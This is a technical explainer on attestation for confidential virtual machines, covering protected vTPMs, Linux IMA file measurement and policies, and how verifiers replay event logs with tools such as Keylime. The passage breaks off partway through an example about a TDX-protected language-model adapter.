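COCONUT-SVSM on TDX uses a third format, in which the vTPM signs its own endorsement certificate and embeds the TDX quote in it. On the Linux mailing list, a developer complained that two or three such vTPMs existed and seemed to have no common design. Bottomley replied that the link was easy to make on SEV-SNP and that the same method would work on other hardware. A verifier still needs different code to read each format.

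### What the 2023 prototype cost

The prototype's vTPM is ephemeral. It makes new keys at every boot and loses all its state when the machine stops. Narayanan and colleagues added 1,500 lines of Rust to an existing SVSM, along with a small C library, a cryptographic library and Microsoft's reference TPM code. They had to adapt these libraries because an SVSM has no operating system beneath it.

The benchmark ran four TPM commands 3,000 times each on a server with two AMD EPYC 7543 processors, and was repeated three times. For comparison, it also measured a host-run vTPM in an ordinary virtual machine and a physical TPM chip.

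| TPM command | Host-run vTPM compared with the SVSM's | Time on the physical TPM | Physical TPM compared with the SVSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read PCRs | 5 times slower | 30 ms | 9,000 times slower |
| Extend a PCR | 1.8 times slower | 9.4 ms | 3,900 times slower |
| Produce a quote | 5 times slower | 262 ms | 25,000 times slower |
| Create a key | 3.5 times slower | 193 ms | 25,000 times slower |

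Both vTPMs require an exit to the hypervisor, but the host-run one was slower because QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, passes each command through a socket to another program. The result therefore shows that placing a vTPM out of the host's reach need not slow it down, but it doesn't show that the protection itself makes it faster.

The comparison with the physical chip needs more caution. A ratio of 25,000 implies that the SVSM's vTPM signs a quote in about ten microseconds, which is surprisingly fast. The paper also describes physical TPMs in general as only about ten times slower than emulated ones.

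Extend latency matters most for runtime measurement because IMA may extend a PCR for thousands of files. At 9.4 milliseconds each, 10,000 extends would take a physical TPM about 94 seconds. Based on its ratio, the prototype would take about 24 milliseconds.

The security analysis assumes that the vTPM's cryptographic library and Microsoft's TPM code have no bugs. If there is a bug, any program in the guest that can send TPM commands can try to exploit it. In this design the vTPM shares VMPL0 with the SVSM, so an attacker who took over the vTPM could forge PCR values and might gain control of the whole guest.

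### Forgetting state or keeping it

An ephemeral vTPM leaves no stored state for the host to steal, alter or replace with an old copy. Bottomley argued that it also simplifies the link to the hardware, because a single report at boot is enough to start trusting the vTPM.

A secret sealed before a restart cannot be unsealed afterwards, which defeats the usual way of unlocking an encrypted disk. Narayanan and colleagues work around this with an intermediate key. The owner seals the disk key under the intermediate key and puts the sealed key in the initial RAM disk. At each boot, the owner attests the machine, encrypts the intermediate key for the new vTPM and sends it over, so that the vTPM can recover the disk key. A person or an automated service therefore has to respond at every boot.

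The KVM Forum presentation *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) sets out the developers' goal of making confidential VMs behave more like ordinary ones. An existing Linux distribution should be able to restart, update itself and unlock its disk through the TPM without handling attestation itself. To support this, the vTPM has to keep its keys and stored data, but the only disk available belongs to the untrusted host.

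Encryption hides the stored state from the host, but the SVSM needs the decryption key before it can start the vTPM. An SVSM has no network software, so a proxy on the host carries messages to a remote attestation server. The SVSM puts a hash of the server's nonce and the SVSM's public key in the report data. If the server accepts the report, it encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so the proxy can deliver the key but not read it. If the server rejects the report, the SVSM stops and the operating system never starts.

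The host can still save an old copy of the encrypted state and supply it later. Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli (2024), in *SVSM vTPM*, warn that such a rollback could make the TPM's counters unreliable and undo updates to the Secure Boot settings. The host could also start two machines from one copy, giving both the same TPM identity. They propose a boot counter that the attestation server keeps and compares with one inside the encrypted state, and a rule that each boot request can succeed only once. With these remedies, a persistent vTPM also depends at every boot on a remote service that must store each machine's history. In return, the guest's operating system can use its TPM in the ordinary way.

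Work on COCONUT-SVSM's vTPM was still under way in 2025. At the start of the year, FOSDEM's *Updates on Coconut SVSM* described a vTPM that recorded measured boot and IMA measurements but kept no state. Garzarella's prototype, described in *AMD SEV-SNP PoC with SVSM, KBS proxy, virtio-blk device, and stateful vTPM*, preserved the vTPM's keys across boots. That autumn, Red Hat's *[SVSM] review upstream PR* listed an encrypted storage format for COCONUT-SVSM as awaiting review and called it an important step toward a fully functional vTPM. The project's documentation still describes its attestation services as experimental.

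Azure offers both vTPMs that keep their state across restarts and vTPMs that discard it. *Ubuntu Confidential VMs on Azure* (Loutfi, 2023) announced the second option in December 2023, for customers who want more separation from the cloud company. Microsoft's example of the document that the paravisor writes includes a setting showing that the vTPM's state is persistent, so a verifier can see which kind a machine has.

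### PCRs or RTMRs

On TDX, a customer can choose between a vTPM's PCRs and the TDX module's four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). The PCRs are more convenient because they separate measurements that the RTMRs combine. Keylime and disk-encryption tools already work with PCRs, and RTMRs alone do not yet offer anything like sealing a disk key to a PCR.

The RTMRs require trust in less software than a protected vTPM does. They belong to the TDX module, which anyone who relies on TDX must trust anyway. A protected vTPM adds the TPM code, its cryptographic library and the layer that hosts them. That layer is fairly small in COCONUT-SVSM, but in OpenHCL it includes a Linux kernel.

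Partitioning removes some of this choice. In Fang and colleagues' design, the RTMRs hold COCONUT-SVSM's launch settings and a fixed marker in each register, while the PCRs hold the operating system's measurements. A verifier can therefore no longer read the guest's boot record from the TDX quote alone. It has to trust L1 to have maintained the PCRs correctly, and the quote identifies which L1 program is running.

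## How does Linux IMA measure files as they are loaded?

After boot, a PCR or RTMR changes only when software extends it. On Linux, that software is usually the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Because IMA is part of the kernel, it can measure programs, libraries and kernel modules whose developers never considered attestation.

### One program start, step by step

Suppose a service on the inference server starts the Python interpreter for the first time since boot.

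1. The service calls `execve`, the system call that runs a new program, with the path `/usr/bin/python3`. The kernel opens the file. Before running any of it, the kernel calls its security hooks, fixed points where security code can inspect an operation. A call trace in the Linux kernel's commit history shows one of these hooks calling IMA's function `ima_bprm_check`.
2. IMA looks in its policy for a rule that matches the operation. If it finds none, the interpreter starts without leaving an entry.
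3. If a rule calls for measurement, IMA reads the whole file and hashes it.
4. IMA appends an entry with the hash and the path to its event log, which it keeps in kernel memory.
5. IMA hashes the entry and extends a PCR with the result. By default this is PCR 10.
6. The hook returns, and the interpreter runs.

The interpreter then maps its shared libraries into memory as executable code. Another hook runs on each mapping, and IMA measures the library in the same way.

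IMA extends the PCR with a program's hash before the program's first instruction runs, so a malicious program can't keep its own hash out. If the host has altered a shared library on the disk, IMA adds that library's hash to PCR 10 before any of its code runs. The relying party can see the hash only in a quote that the server requests afterwards, so the server should load all its code before it asks for the key to the model's weights.

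If the TPM fails to extend the PCR, the kernel writes a message to the system's audit log and the program still starts. IMA's event log then contains an entry that the PCR doesn't reflect, so the two no longer match.

IMA measures a file when something accesses it and does not check the copy in memory afterward. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* puts later changes to memory, such as code that an intruder injects into a running server, out of scope.

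### What a log entry contains

IMA's text log has one line per entry, in a format that the Linux kernel documentation's *dm ima* page sets out. The interpreter's line might look like this, with both hashes shortened:

`10 5f3a… ima-ng sha256:9c41… /usr/bin/python3`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `10` | The PCR that IMA extended |
| `5f3a…` | The template hash, computed over the file hash and path together |
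| `ima-ng` | The template, or entry format |
| `sha256:9c41…` | The hash of the file's contents, with the name of the hash function |
| `/usr/bin/python3` | The path the kernel used to open the file, which may be a link |

IMA extends the PCR with the template hash. This hash covers the file's path, so the same bytes under another path produce a different entry. Among the other templates, `ima-sig` adds the file's signature, and `ima-buf` stores data that did not come from a file, such as the command line for a new kernel.

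In this log the template hash is a 20-byte SHA-1 hash, and researchers can construct two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes two ways kernels fill a TPM's SHA-256 bank. One pads the SHA-1 hash with 12 zero bytes, which doesn't make it stronger. The other hashes the entry again with SHA-256. A verifier must know which method the kernel uses to recompute the PCR.

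The first entry in the log has the name `boot_aggregate` instead of a file path. IMA creates this entry when it starts by hashing PCRs 0 to 9, which hold the measured-boot record of the firmware, bootloader and kernel. A verifier who has those PCR values can recompute the hash and confirm that the log belongs to the same boot.

If IMA finds no TPM, it has no PCRs to hash, so the `boot_aggregate` hash is all zeros. Safford (2026), in *[PATCH] ima*, quotes a log line from another developer's test that shows this. IMA still keeps its log, but the verifier has no register value to check it against, so anyone who controls the program that sends the log could leave out lines without being caught.

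### What the policies cover

Without a policy, IMA records almost nothing. *Securing Confidential VMs in Public Clouds*, by Asadujjaman, Pontes and colleagues, reports that a Google Cloud TDX machine had one IMA entry after boot with the default setting and 1,978 with the built-in `tcb` policy.

An administrator selects one or more built-in policies on the kernel command line, for example with `ima_policy=tcb`. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes five such policies.

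| Policy | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `tcb` | Measures programs when they start, files mapped as executable code, and files that root opens for reading | Files that only other users read, such as an unprivileged server's scripts or weights |
| `appraise_tcb` | Checks files owned by root and can block them | Files with any other owner |
| `secure_boot` | Checks signatures on kernel modules, firmware, IMA policies and replacement kernels | Ordinary programs and libraries |
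| `fail_securely` | Makes signature checks fail on certain file systems where the kernel can't rely on them | Everything else, since it only makes other checks stricter |
| `critical_data` | Measures important kernel data, such as the state of the SELinux access controls | All files |

Only `tcb` would help much to identify the software on the inference server, and what it records depends on which user runs that software. If the server runs as an ordinary user, the log includes the interpreter and its compiled modules but not the Python scripts, which the interpreter reads as data. If the server runs as root, IMA also measures the scripts and the weights, along with every settings file, temporary file and log file that a root process reads. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* notes that files which change often will have no approved hashes, and that a verifier cannot recover a file's contents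 from its hash.

The number of entries can also become unmanageable. A reasonable policy produces about 5,000 entries at boot, according to the IMA documentation, and the log can grow to 100,000 over time. A policy that measures fast-changing files such as those in `/var/log` can produce several hundred thousand. The Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* calls the default policies "not very useful on a general-purpose machine" and recommends custom rules.

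The `tcb` policy also exempts some file systems. It skips `/proc` and `/sys`, which present kernel data as files. It used to skip tmpfs, an in-memory file system, so an intruder could copy a program there and run it without leaving a log entry. A Linux kernel change from January 2025 narrowed this exemption to files that a program opens in the ordinary way, so the policy now measures programs run from tmpfs but still not data files that root reads from it.

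A custom policy consists of rules, each with an action and some conditions. For the inference server, a short one might be:

```
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ fowner=1001
```

Under these rules, IMA measures programs as they start, files mapped as executable code, kernel modules, new IMA policies, and any file owned by user 1001 when a program opens it for reading. If the operator makes that user the owner of the server's scripts, they appear in the log whichever user reads them. Root's log files and temporary files are not measured when they are read. The policy misses settings files and scripts with other owners, and code that arrives over the network without being saved as a file. An intruder with root access can exploit the ownership rule by making another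 user the owner of a malicious script, so that reading it is not logged.

### Recording the policy itself

A verifier who doesn't know the policy can't tell whether a missing entry means that the machine didn't load the file or that the policy didn't cover it. Measured boot records a policy chosen on the command line. A program can load a custom policy later by writing the rules to `/sys/kernel/security/ima/policy`. The rules take effect when the program closes the file, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008). Intel advises loading a custom policy in the initial RAM disk or early in the boot, because IMA can't apply the new rules to anything that loaded before them.

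Some kernels require a signature on every new policy. On others, root could until recently write rules directly, and IMA would neither check nor measure them. Two changes by Enrico Bravi, dated 4 August 2026 in the Linux kernel's history, address this. The first makes IMA record the text of the whole policy when it takes effect, in an entry called `ima_policy_loaded`. The second makes IMA record whatever a program writes to the policy file, before the kernel parses it and even if the kernel then rejects it. IMA therefore records even a malformed policy designed to exploit a parser bug, provided that a rule for measuring policies is already active.

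The timing fits Linux 7.3, which stopped accepting new features when its first test version came out on 30 August, according to OSTechNix. On older kernels, it is safest to put the custom policy in a measured initial RAM disk and require signatures on any later policy.

### Caching and changed files

After IMA measures a file, it marks it as measured and skips the hashing on later accesses. Otherwise, it would hash the Python interpreter every time a script started, which would slow the machine down. IMA has to clear the mark when the file's contents change, or it would not measure the new version.

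IMA detects changes using a counter that the file system updates. It had switched to a newer counter that some file systems don't provide. Since Linux 7.1, it falls back to the older one on those file systems, and if a file system has neither, it assumes that the file has changed. This may cause some unnecessary hashing but won't miss a change. IMA's maintainer submitted the fix in April (Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*). Another change, from August 2026, clears the mark as soon as a program asks to truncate a file, so that IMA measures the file again on its next access.

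IMA also avoids duplicate entries. Before adding an entry, it looks up the template hash in a table of those it has already recorded, and drops the entry if it finds a match. Suppose an administrator updates a library from version 1 to version 2 and then goes back to version 1, and programs load the library each time. The log lists version 1 and then version 2, but the return to version 1 adds nothing because that entry already exists. Someone reading the log can therefore tell that an unapproved version was loaded since boot, but not which version is in use now. A kernel build option removes the duplicate check, which makes the log longer.

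The log normally stays in kernel memory until the machine restarts, which burdens servers that run for months. Since Linux 7.2, a privileged program can move old records out and delete them. Zohar warned in June 2026 that deleting records breaks remote attestation unless someone keeps them for the verifier, and put the feature behind a build option for that reason.

Linux can also replace its kernel without restarting the machine, using a mechanism called kexec. In a confidential VM, the switch leaves the launch digest and the PCRs unchanged because the virtual hardware doesn't reset. IMA can be configured with rules to measure the new kernel, its initial RAM disk and its command line before the switch. The old event log must also carry over to the new kernel, because PCR 10 still includes all its entries.

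### Files that change during measurement

A hash is of little use if another program can change the file after it is hashed but before it is used. IMA therefore writes an entry called a violation when a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, or opens a file for writing while another is still reading it.

A violation entry contains the file's name but has zeros in place of the template hash, and IMA extends the PCR with a value of all ones. The verifier can therefore identify the affected file but not its contents, and it has to use all ones for that entry when it recomputes the PCR.

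Many violations are harmless. The IMA documentation gives the example of searching the audit log with `grep` while the audit service is still writing to it. But an intruder who held a script open for writing while the server read it would cause the same kind of entry. A verifier could tolerate violations for a few named log files and reject the rest, although it is simpler to write a policy that doesn't measure logs. Zohar also limited repeated violation entries in two Linux kernel changes from April 2025.

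### Appraisal can block a file

IMA's other main function, appraisal, compares a file with a stored hash or signature and refuses access if the check fails. A program that tries to open the file gets a "Permission denied" error. Appraisal happens entirely on the machine and needs neither a TPM nor a remote verifier. (IMA can also write file hashes to the system's audit log, for use in later investigations.)

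The file system keeps the stored value with the file, in an extended attribute called `security.ima`. To set up hashes, an administrator starts the machine in "fix" mode and reads every file, and the kernel fills in the attributes. In "enforce" mode, the kernel checks each file against its stored value. If the policy covers writing, the kernel also updates the attribute after an authorized change.

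Hashes alone don't protect a confidential VM, because the host can change a library on the disk and write the matching hash into the library's label. The Extended Verification Module (EVM), a companion to IMA, addresses this with a keyed hash over the labels, which nobody can compute without the key. A second key encrypts that key, and the TPM protects the second key. In a confidential VM, EVM therefore needs a vTPM that keeps its keys across restarts.

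Signatures suit this situation better because the host can't produce a valid one for an altered library. The software's maker signs each file with a private key that never enters the machine, and the kernel checks the signature with a public key on a protected list. The kernel adds a key to that list only if a key it already trusts has signed the new key's certificate. The measured-boot record still has to show that enforce mode was on.

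Even then, the host could replace a library with an older release that has a known flaw, because the maker's signature on the old release is still valid. The host could also swap the names of two signed programs, since neither the hash nor the signature covers the file name. The IMA documentation gives the example of renaming `mv`, which moves files, to `rm`, which deletes them. Appraisal would not block either change. IMA's measurement log contains the old release's hash and the unexpected name, so a verifier can detect both changes, but only after the code has loaded. A cautious operator would therefore use appraisal to block unsigned code and measurement to see which signed code ran.

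### A TPM that is ready in time

In a confidential VM, a vTPM in an SVSM or a paravisor gives IMA a trustworthy PCR, and the kernel needs no changes.

IMA looks for a TPM only once, when it starts. If the TPM's driver isn't ready, the kernel prints "No TPM chip found, activating TPM-bypass!" and IMA extends no PCR until the next boot. This happened on some Arm machines and with TPM chips attached over SPI, a serial connection. The kernel starts its built-in parts in fixed stages, but these TPM drivers have to wait for other drivers, so they may not be ready until after IMA has started.

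In April 2026, McDowell (2026), in *security*, proposed that IMA try to start at the usual stage and, if it found no TPM, try again at the next one. Moore (2026), in *security*, asked why IMA shouldn't always start at the later stage. A later start might miss files that the kernel loaded between the two stages. To check, Zohar (2026), in *[PATCH] ima*, wrote a test version that started IMA early and added a second `boot_aggregate` entry at the later stage. A late start would miss any entries between the two `boot_aggregate` entries. Yeoreum Yun of Arm ran the test and found only the kernel's version between them, which IMA itself records as part of starting up. Zohar had cautioned that the result could differ between systems.

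The developers settled on a build option, `IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC`, that moves IMA's start to the later stage. The option comes with a warning that if a component built into the kernel runs a helper program from the initial RAM disk before IMA starts, IMA may not measure the files involved. The option also changes the name of the first log entry so that a verifier can tell when IMA started. Moore, in *[PATCH v6 1/4] security*, considered the work unsuitable for Linux 7.2, which was about to open for new features. The Linux kernel's history dates both the option and the policy changes to 4 August 2026, which is consistent with their inclusion in Linux 7.3.

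A vTPM with a slow driver could cause the same failure. The relying party should therefore reject a log whose `boot_aggregate` is all zeros or a PCR 10 still at its starting value.

### Extending a hardware register instead

Using one of a TDX machine's RTMRs for IMA would avoid the need to trust a vTPM. Intel's paper describes a modified kernel that does this. The hooks, policies and log work as before, but a new function, `ima_rtmr_extend`, sends each entry's hash to an RTMR instead of a PCR. RTMRs accept only SHA-384 values, so the modified IMA uses SHA-384 for the template hash.

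Intel's example measures the program that collects evidence on the machine and sends it to the company's verification service. If someone replaces that program with one that forges evidence, the replacement's hash goes into the RTMR and appears in the quote. However, Intel warned that its code might not be accepted into mainline Linux, the version that the kernel's developers release.

Asadujjaman and colleagues built their own version in 2024 and showed that their modified kernel could extend an RTMR on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, but not on Azure, which blocked the necessary instruction. Their published code uses RTMR 2, which by convention already holds the measurements of the kernel and its command line. Adding file measurements to the same register means its value is no longer fixed after boot, which makes the boot record harder to check. Using RTMR 3 for the file measurements would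 avoid this problem.

The researchers started a Google Cloud machine 30 times under each of three policies and saw no significant slowdown compared with an unmodified kernel. But they timed each start only up to IMA's last message in the kernel log, so the timings may not include measurement of programs that started later. Matching the log of 1,978 entries against an expected value took 0.022 seconds, compared with 0.017 seconds for a log with one entry.

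Thousands of extends would add only milliseconds with a protected vTPM as fast as the prototype by Narayanan and colleagues. Hashing the files takes additional time, which grows with their size.

Lu's *IMA*, a 2024 patch for the Linux distribution openEuler, connects IMA to virtCCA, Huawei's confidential VM technology. When the kernel detects that it is running in a virtCCA machine, it skips the search for a TPM. It extends the first of virtCCA's runtime registers with each log entry and uses the machine's launch measurement as the `boot_aggregate`. The launch measurement covers less than PCRs 0 to 9 do. If it covers only the firmware, the log's first entry does not depend on which kernel the firmware loaded.

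### The proposal for a common layer

Companies were each patching IMA for their own hardware, so in June 2025 Gong Ruiqi proposed a common "root of trust" layer. IMA would call this layer to initialize the hardware, compute the `boot_aggregate` and extend a register. TPM, TDX and virtCCA would each have their own driver for it. Gong's four patches built the layer and moved the existing TPM code behind it.

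Bottomley (2025), in *[PATCH -next RFC 0/4] IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*, objected within hours because Linux already had a common layer for confidential-computing hardware, which exposes RTMRs as files, and Gong was building a second one. Bottomley thought that the existing layer could in principle handle TPMs too, and that IMA should use it.

In reply, Zohar (2025), in *[PATCH -next RFC 0/4] IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* asked Gong to preserve the security guarantees that existing IMA users relied on, or to explain clearly why that wasn't possible. For instance, she wanted the kernel to keep using the TPM if nobody chose a root of trust on the command line. She also asked whether Gong meant to support several roots at once, and suggested finding an acronym other than "RoT".

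Neither objection ruled the idea out, but mainline Linux hasn't adopted it. According to the Linux kernel's history, the only changes to IMA were a new boot option in Linux 6.17, and two cleanups and a bug fix in 6.18 (Zohar (2025), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*). The later history, up to August 2026, contains no support for RTMRs or any other root of trust. In Linux 7.3, the latest finished version as of November 2026, IMA can extend only a TPM's PCRs. The owner of a TDX machine who wants IMA's log in a quote therefore needs either a protected vTPM or a kernel with extra patches.

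If an ordinary program reads new entries from IMA's log and extends RTMR 3 with them, the register will always be slightly behind the log. When a malicious program starts with root access, IMA logs its hash, but the malicious program can stop the copying program before that hash reaches RTMR 3. The attacker then sends the verifier a log that ends just before the malicious entry, and that log matches the register. When the kernel extends RTMR 3 itself, the hash is in the register before the malicious program can run.

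## How does a verifier check an event log?

When a register's value differs from the expected one, the verifier needs the event log to tell whether the cause was a malicious library or a routine update. The log is unsigned and often comes from a machine that an intruder may control, so the verifier can trust it only after replay, which means recomputing the register's value from the log and comparing the result with the value in a signed quote.

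### From quote to verdict

1. Check the quote. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, and confirms that the quote contains its own nonce. It may also require that the processor's security firmware is current.
2. Replay the log. Starting from the register's initial value, usually zero, the verifier extends a simulated register with each entry's hash, in the order of the log.
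3. Compare. The simulated value has to equal the value in the quote, for every register that the verifier relies on.
4. Judge the entries. The verifier decides whether it accepts each program, file or setting in the log.

If replay fails for any register, Intel's verification service treats the log as untrustworthy and returns an error, according to Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024). Replay can fail for mundane reasons, such as when the log contains SHA-256 hashes but the machine's TPM has its SHA-256 bank switched off.

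A toy register makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It holds a number from 0 to 96, starts at 0, and uses this rule in place of a hash function:

new value = (10 × old value + entry) mod 97

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The toy is insecure and only illustrates the steps.

| Entries in the log | After one entry | After two entries |
|---|---|---|
| 23, then 41 | 23 | 271 mod 97 = 77 |
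| 41, then 23 | 41 | 433 mod 97 = 45 |
| 41 alone, with 23 dropped | 41 | |

Suppose the quote contains 77, and an intruder can edit the log but not the quote. Swapping the log's two entries makes it replay to 45, and deleting the 23 makes it replay to 41. The verifier rejects both versions because neither result matches the quote.

The toy example is insecure because anyone can solve for an entry that leads to a chosen value. Suppose a malicious program with entry 50 starts in place of the approved program with entry 23. The intruder can then extend the register with 62, which brings it to 562 mod 97 = 77, and send the verifier a false log that lists 23 and 41. The log matches the quote. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to find the equivalent of 62, so the log needs no protection of its own. For this reason, the Trusted Computing Group's *Canonical Event Log Format* (2020), a draft from the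 industry body behind the TPM standard, allows machines to keep event logs in insecure places.

A match shows that the log includes everything that went into the register. Software that nobody measured is missing from both.

### Hashes and descriptions

Replay uses only the hashes in the log, not the text beside them. The Trusted Computing Group's draft separates critical data, which the verifier needs to check a record or assess the machine, from informative data, which is not measured. A firmware entry might include a version string to help the verifier look up the right reference value. An intruder could change that string to name a newer release, and replay would still succeed. The verifier can therefore use the string to find a reference value but shouldn't treat it as evidence.

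Sometimes the verifier does need the data itself. Intel gives a sample policy that searches the log for the PCR 7 entry named `SecureBoot` and requires its value to be true. This lets a verifier check one setting and ignore everything else that affects the register. The firmware's hash for this kind of entry covers the setting's name and value, so a careful verifier hashes those bytes and compares the result with the logged hash before relying on them. Otherwise an intruder could change "false" to "true" in the log without changing the hash.

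The verifier also has to parse the log before it can check whether the log is genuine, so its parser must safely handle input that an attacker wrote.

### Firmware, IMA and the Canonical Event Log

On a TDX machine, the Confidential Computing Event Log (CCEL) holds the boot record. It contains the hashes needed to reconstruct MRTD and the RTMRs, according to Xu, in *[edk2-devel] [PATCH 5/8] MdePkg*. The firmware passes the log to the operating system through a table that holds only the log's address and length. A Linux change by Kuppuswamy lets ordinary programs read the log. The kernel's startup code adds entries for the initial RAM disk and the command line.

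The CCEL uses TCG2, the format of TPM firmware logs. Bottomley describes a record as having a register number, an event type number, one or more hashes, and up to 4 GB of data about the event. The header's register number is 0 in a TPM log but 1 on TDX, because 0 stands for MRTD there. Linux's parser accepted only 0, and Yang proposed dropping that check on confidential machines.

A firmware log may have 50 entries. IMA's list is far longer and uses a different format, and systemd, which starts services on most Linux machines, keeps a separate log of its own measurements.

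The Trusted Computing Group designed the Canonical Event Log (CEL) to hold all of these in one format. A CEL record has four fields: a record number, a register number, the hashes and the content, which can be a converted firmware or IMA record. Firmware logs need no record numbers because their entries sit one after another in memory. A runtime log can grow too large for the machine and may be moved elsewhere in pieces. The record numbers let a verifier put the pieces back in order and notice missing records. Version 1.1, published in October 2025, can be encoded in a simple binary format, in CBOR, which is also binary, or in JSON, which is text.

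### The 2024 argument over a format

In 2024, Linux developers disagreed about whether the kernel should keep a log for runtime registers and what format it should use. Bottomley wanted TCG2, which existing tools could read, and considered IMA's private format "a mistake long ago". Xing replied that TCG2's event types describe firmware and suggested a text file with one event per line. Each line would begin with a web address where readers could look up what the rest meant, and the kernel would extend the register with the line's hash. Any verifier could then replay any log without understanding the events in it. Bottomley responded with a link to an xkcd comic in which an attempt to replace fourteen competing standards produces a fifteenth. Xing agreed and added that having no log was always an option.

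Xing also had two objections to CEL. The first was that each content type needs a number from the specification, and systemd had none. It wrote the string "systemd" instead, which works only in JSON and doesn't conform to the standard. The second, more fundamental objection was that CEL hashes only some of the bytes in an event, and which bytes it hashes depends on the content type, so a verifier can't confirm that an event's content matches its hash unless it understands that type. By early March, Xing had nevertheless discussed the problem with engineers at Alibaba and Intel and proposed a CEL-conformant design for Confidential Containers, an open-source project.

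Bottomley and Xing also differed on whether two logs can share a register. Bottomley said they can't, because neither log would replay by itself. Xing proposed beginning each log with the register's current value. The verifier would replay one log to its end and then look for the log that starts with the resulting value. This works if one log ends before the next begins, but not if two programs take turns extending the register.

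A version that Xing posted in September 2024 included a log. By March 2025 the log was gone, and Xing explained that no format fitted every application and that the kernel didn't have to solve the problem. Bottomley thought it was a mistake to look for a universal format, because each subsystem could use its own and label it. He added that subsystems that didn't trust each other would use separate registers and logs anyway, so that a verifier could replay them separately. Separate registers are harder to provide on TDX, which has only one free, than on a TPM. Since the kernel keeps no log for RTMR 3, a verifier has to read whatever format the machine's owner chose.

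### When the log runs ahead of the quote

The CCEL stops growing once the machine has booted, so a verifier can require the whole log to match. IMA's log may grow while a program is collecting the evidence. After the program gets a quote from the TPM, the kernel may measure more files before the program reads the log. The kernel also adds each entry to the log shortly before it extends the PCR, and the TPM may produce a quote between these two steps. In both cases, the log has entries that the quoted value doesn't include.

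The IMA documentation treats these extra entries as normal. The verifier replays one entry at a time and stops when the result equals the quoted value. In the toy example, the quote is 77 and the log contains 23, 41 and 8. The replay reaches 77 after the second entry, so the verifier sets the 8 aside. If it reaches the end of the log without a match, it rejects the log. As long as the program reads the log after getting the quote, no quoted entry should be missing. The entries are also in the right order, because the kernel finishes adding and extending one entry before it starts on the next.

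The quote doesn't protect the surplus entries, so an intruder could have forged or deleted some of them. The next quote will cover the genuine ones. Until then, the verifier's decision applies only to the machine's state when the TPM signed the quote, not to programs that started later.

Sending a separate reading of PCR 10 with the quote doesn't help, because the register may change between the two operations. A program could repeat both until the values match, but this might take many attempts early on, when IMA is measuring many files, and the verifier might time out.

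IMA can spread its measurements over several PCRs, but it lists them all in one log, so the verifier has only one stopping point to find, the last entry the quote covers. A TPM quote contains a single hash of all the chosen PCRs. If IMA kept three logs with up to 20 surplus entries in each, the verifier might have to try 21³ = 9,261 combinations of stopping points to match that hash. The IMA documentation therefore warns kernel developers never to split the log. A TDX quote lists each register separately, so the verifier could find each stopping point independently.

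### Judging the entries

Replaying the log is mechanical, but deciding which entries to accept takes much more work because someone has to know what software the machine should be running. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, shows what this involves.

A Keylime agent on the machine supplies quotes of PCR 10 along with IMA's log. The Keylime verifier, on another machine, polls the agent and checks each log entry against a runtime policy. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, the core of the policy is an allowlist of one or more accepted hashes for each file path. The policy can also contain patterns for paths to ignore, hashes of keys that the kernel may load, and public keys for checking file signatures. In the documentation's test, root runs a script that isn't on the allowlist, `/root/evil_script.sh`. After the script has run, the verifier counts 781 good entries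 and one unknown file, marks the machine as failed and stops polling it.

The allowlist needs reference values, and Keylime's policy tool can collect them in several ways. Each has a drawback.

| Source of the hashes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The files on a machine | Covers everything on its disk | Also approves anything an intruder has already put there |
| An existing IMA log | Short, with only the files that IMA measured | A program that runs once a month may be missing |
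| Package repositories | Doesn't depend on the state of any one machine | Omits software built in-house and may include old releases with known flaws |

The Keylime project advises building the policy on an offline computer and signing its hash, because anyone who can change the policy can approve their own malware.

An intruder can hide programs in any path that the policy ignores. If it ignores everything under `/tmp`, for example, the verifier will skip the entries for programs run from there. IMA's own policy can create the same gap. Keylime's demonstration policy for IMA doesn't measure files on overlayfs, a layered file system that container engines commonly use, and includes the comment "we almost always want to ignore them". If an operator copied this policy to an inference server that runs its model in a container, IMA wouldn't measure the program that handles the weights, and the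 server would pass every check even if someone had altered that program.

Signatures allow a much shorter policy. If IMA's log includes them, the verifier needs only the maker's public key, and new releases pass without a new list. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 packages include file signatures, and Keylime can take the signing key from IMA's log if the key matches a hash in the policy. However, old releases and renamed programs also pass, as they do with appraisal on the machine itself. An allowlist catches both if it has the right hashes for each path.

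Another test in Keylime's documentation damages a signature by adding one byte to a signed program and running it again. The verifier reports one bad signature and 3,042 good entries. The bad entry stays in the log until the machine restarts, so an administrator who accidentally signs a file with the wrong hash function and runs it has to restart the machine before the verifier will accept it again.

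Services can start in a different order each time, because replay follows the order in which events happened and the allowlist has no order. The verifier still needs to check the positions of a few entries. For example, the `boot_aggregate` entry should come first, and a custom IMA policy should come before the programs it is supposed to cover.

The verifier has to run somewhere the adversary doesn't control. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which customers who rent whole physical servers can run the Keylime verifier themselves and write their own lists of approved software. Attestation added about 25% to server setup time. Those servers had physical TPMs. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that with a virtual TPM, Keylime depends on the integrity of the host. A vTPM in an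 SVSM or paravisor removes that dependence, unless the customer runs the verifier on the same untrusted host.

### An automatic update that blocked a key

With exact reference values, every software update looks like an attack until someone approves the update. Li, Ma and Yan (2026) encountered this problem in November 2026, as they describe in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. They ran a language model on TDX machines at Google Cloud with an encrypted adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes the model. The adapter's owner would release the decryption key only after a verifier had checked the quote, replayed the CCEL against the RTMRs and compared the results with reference hashes.

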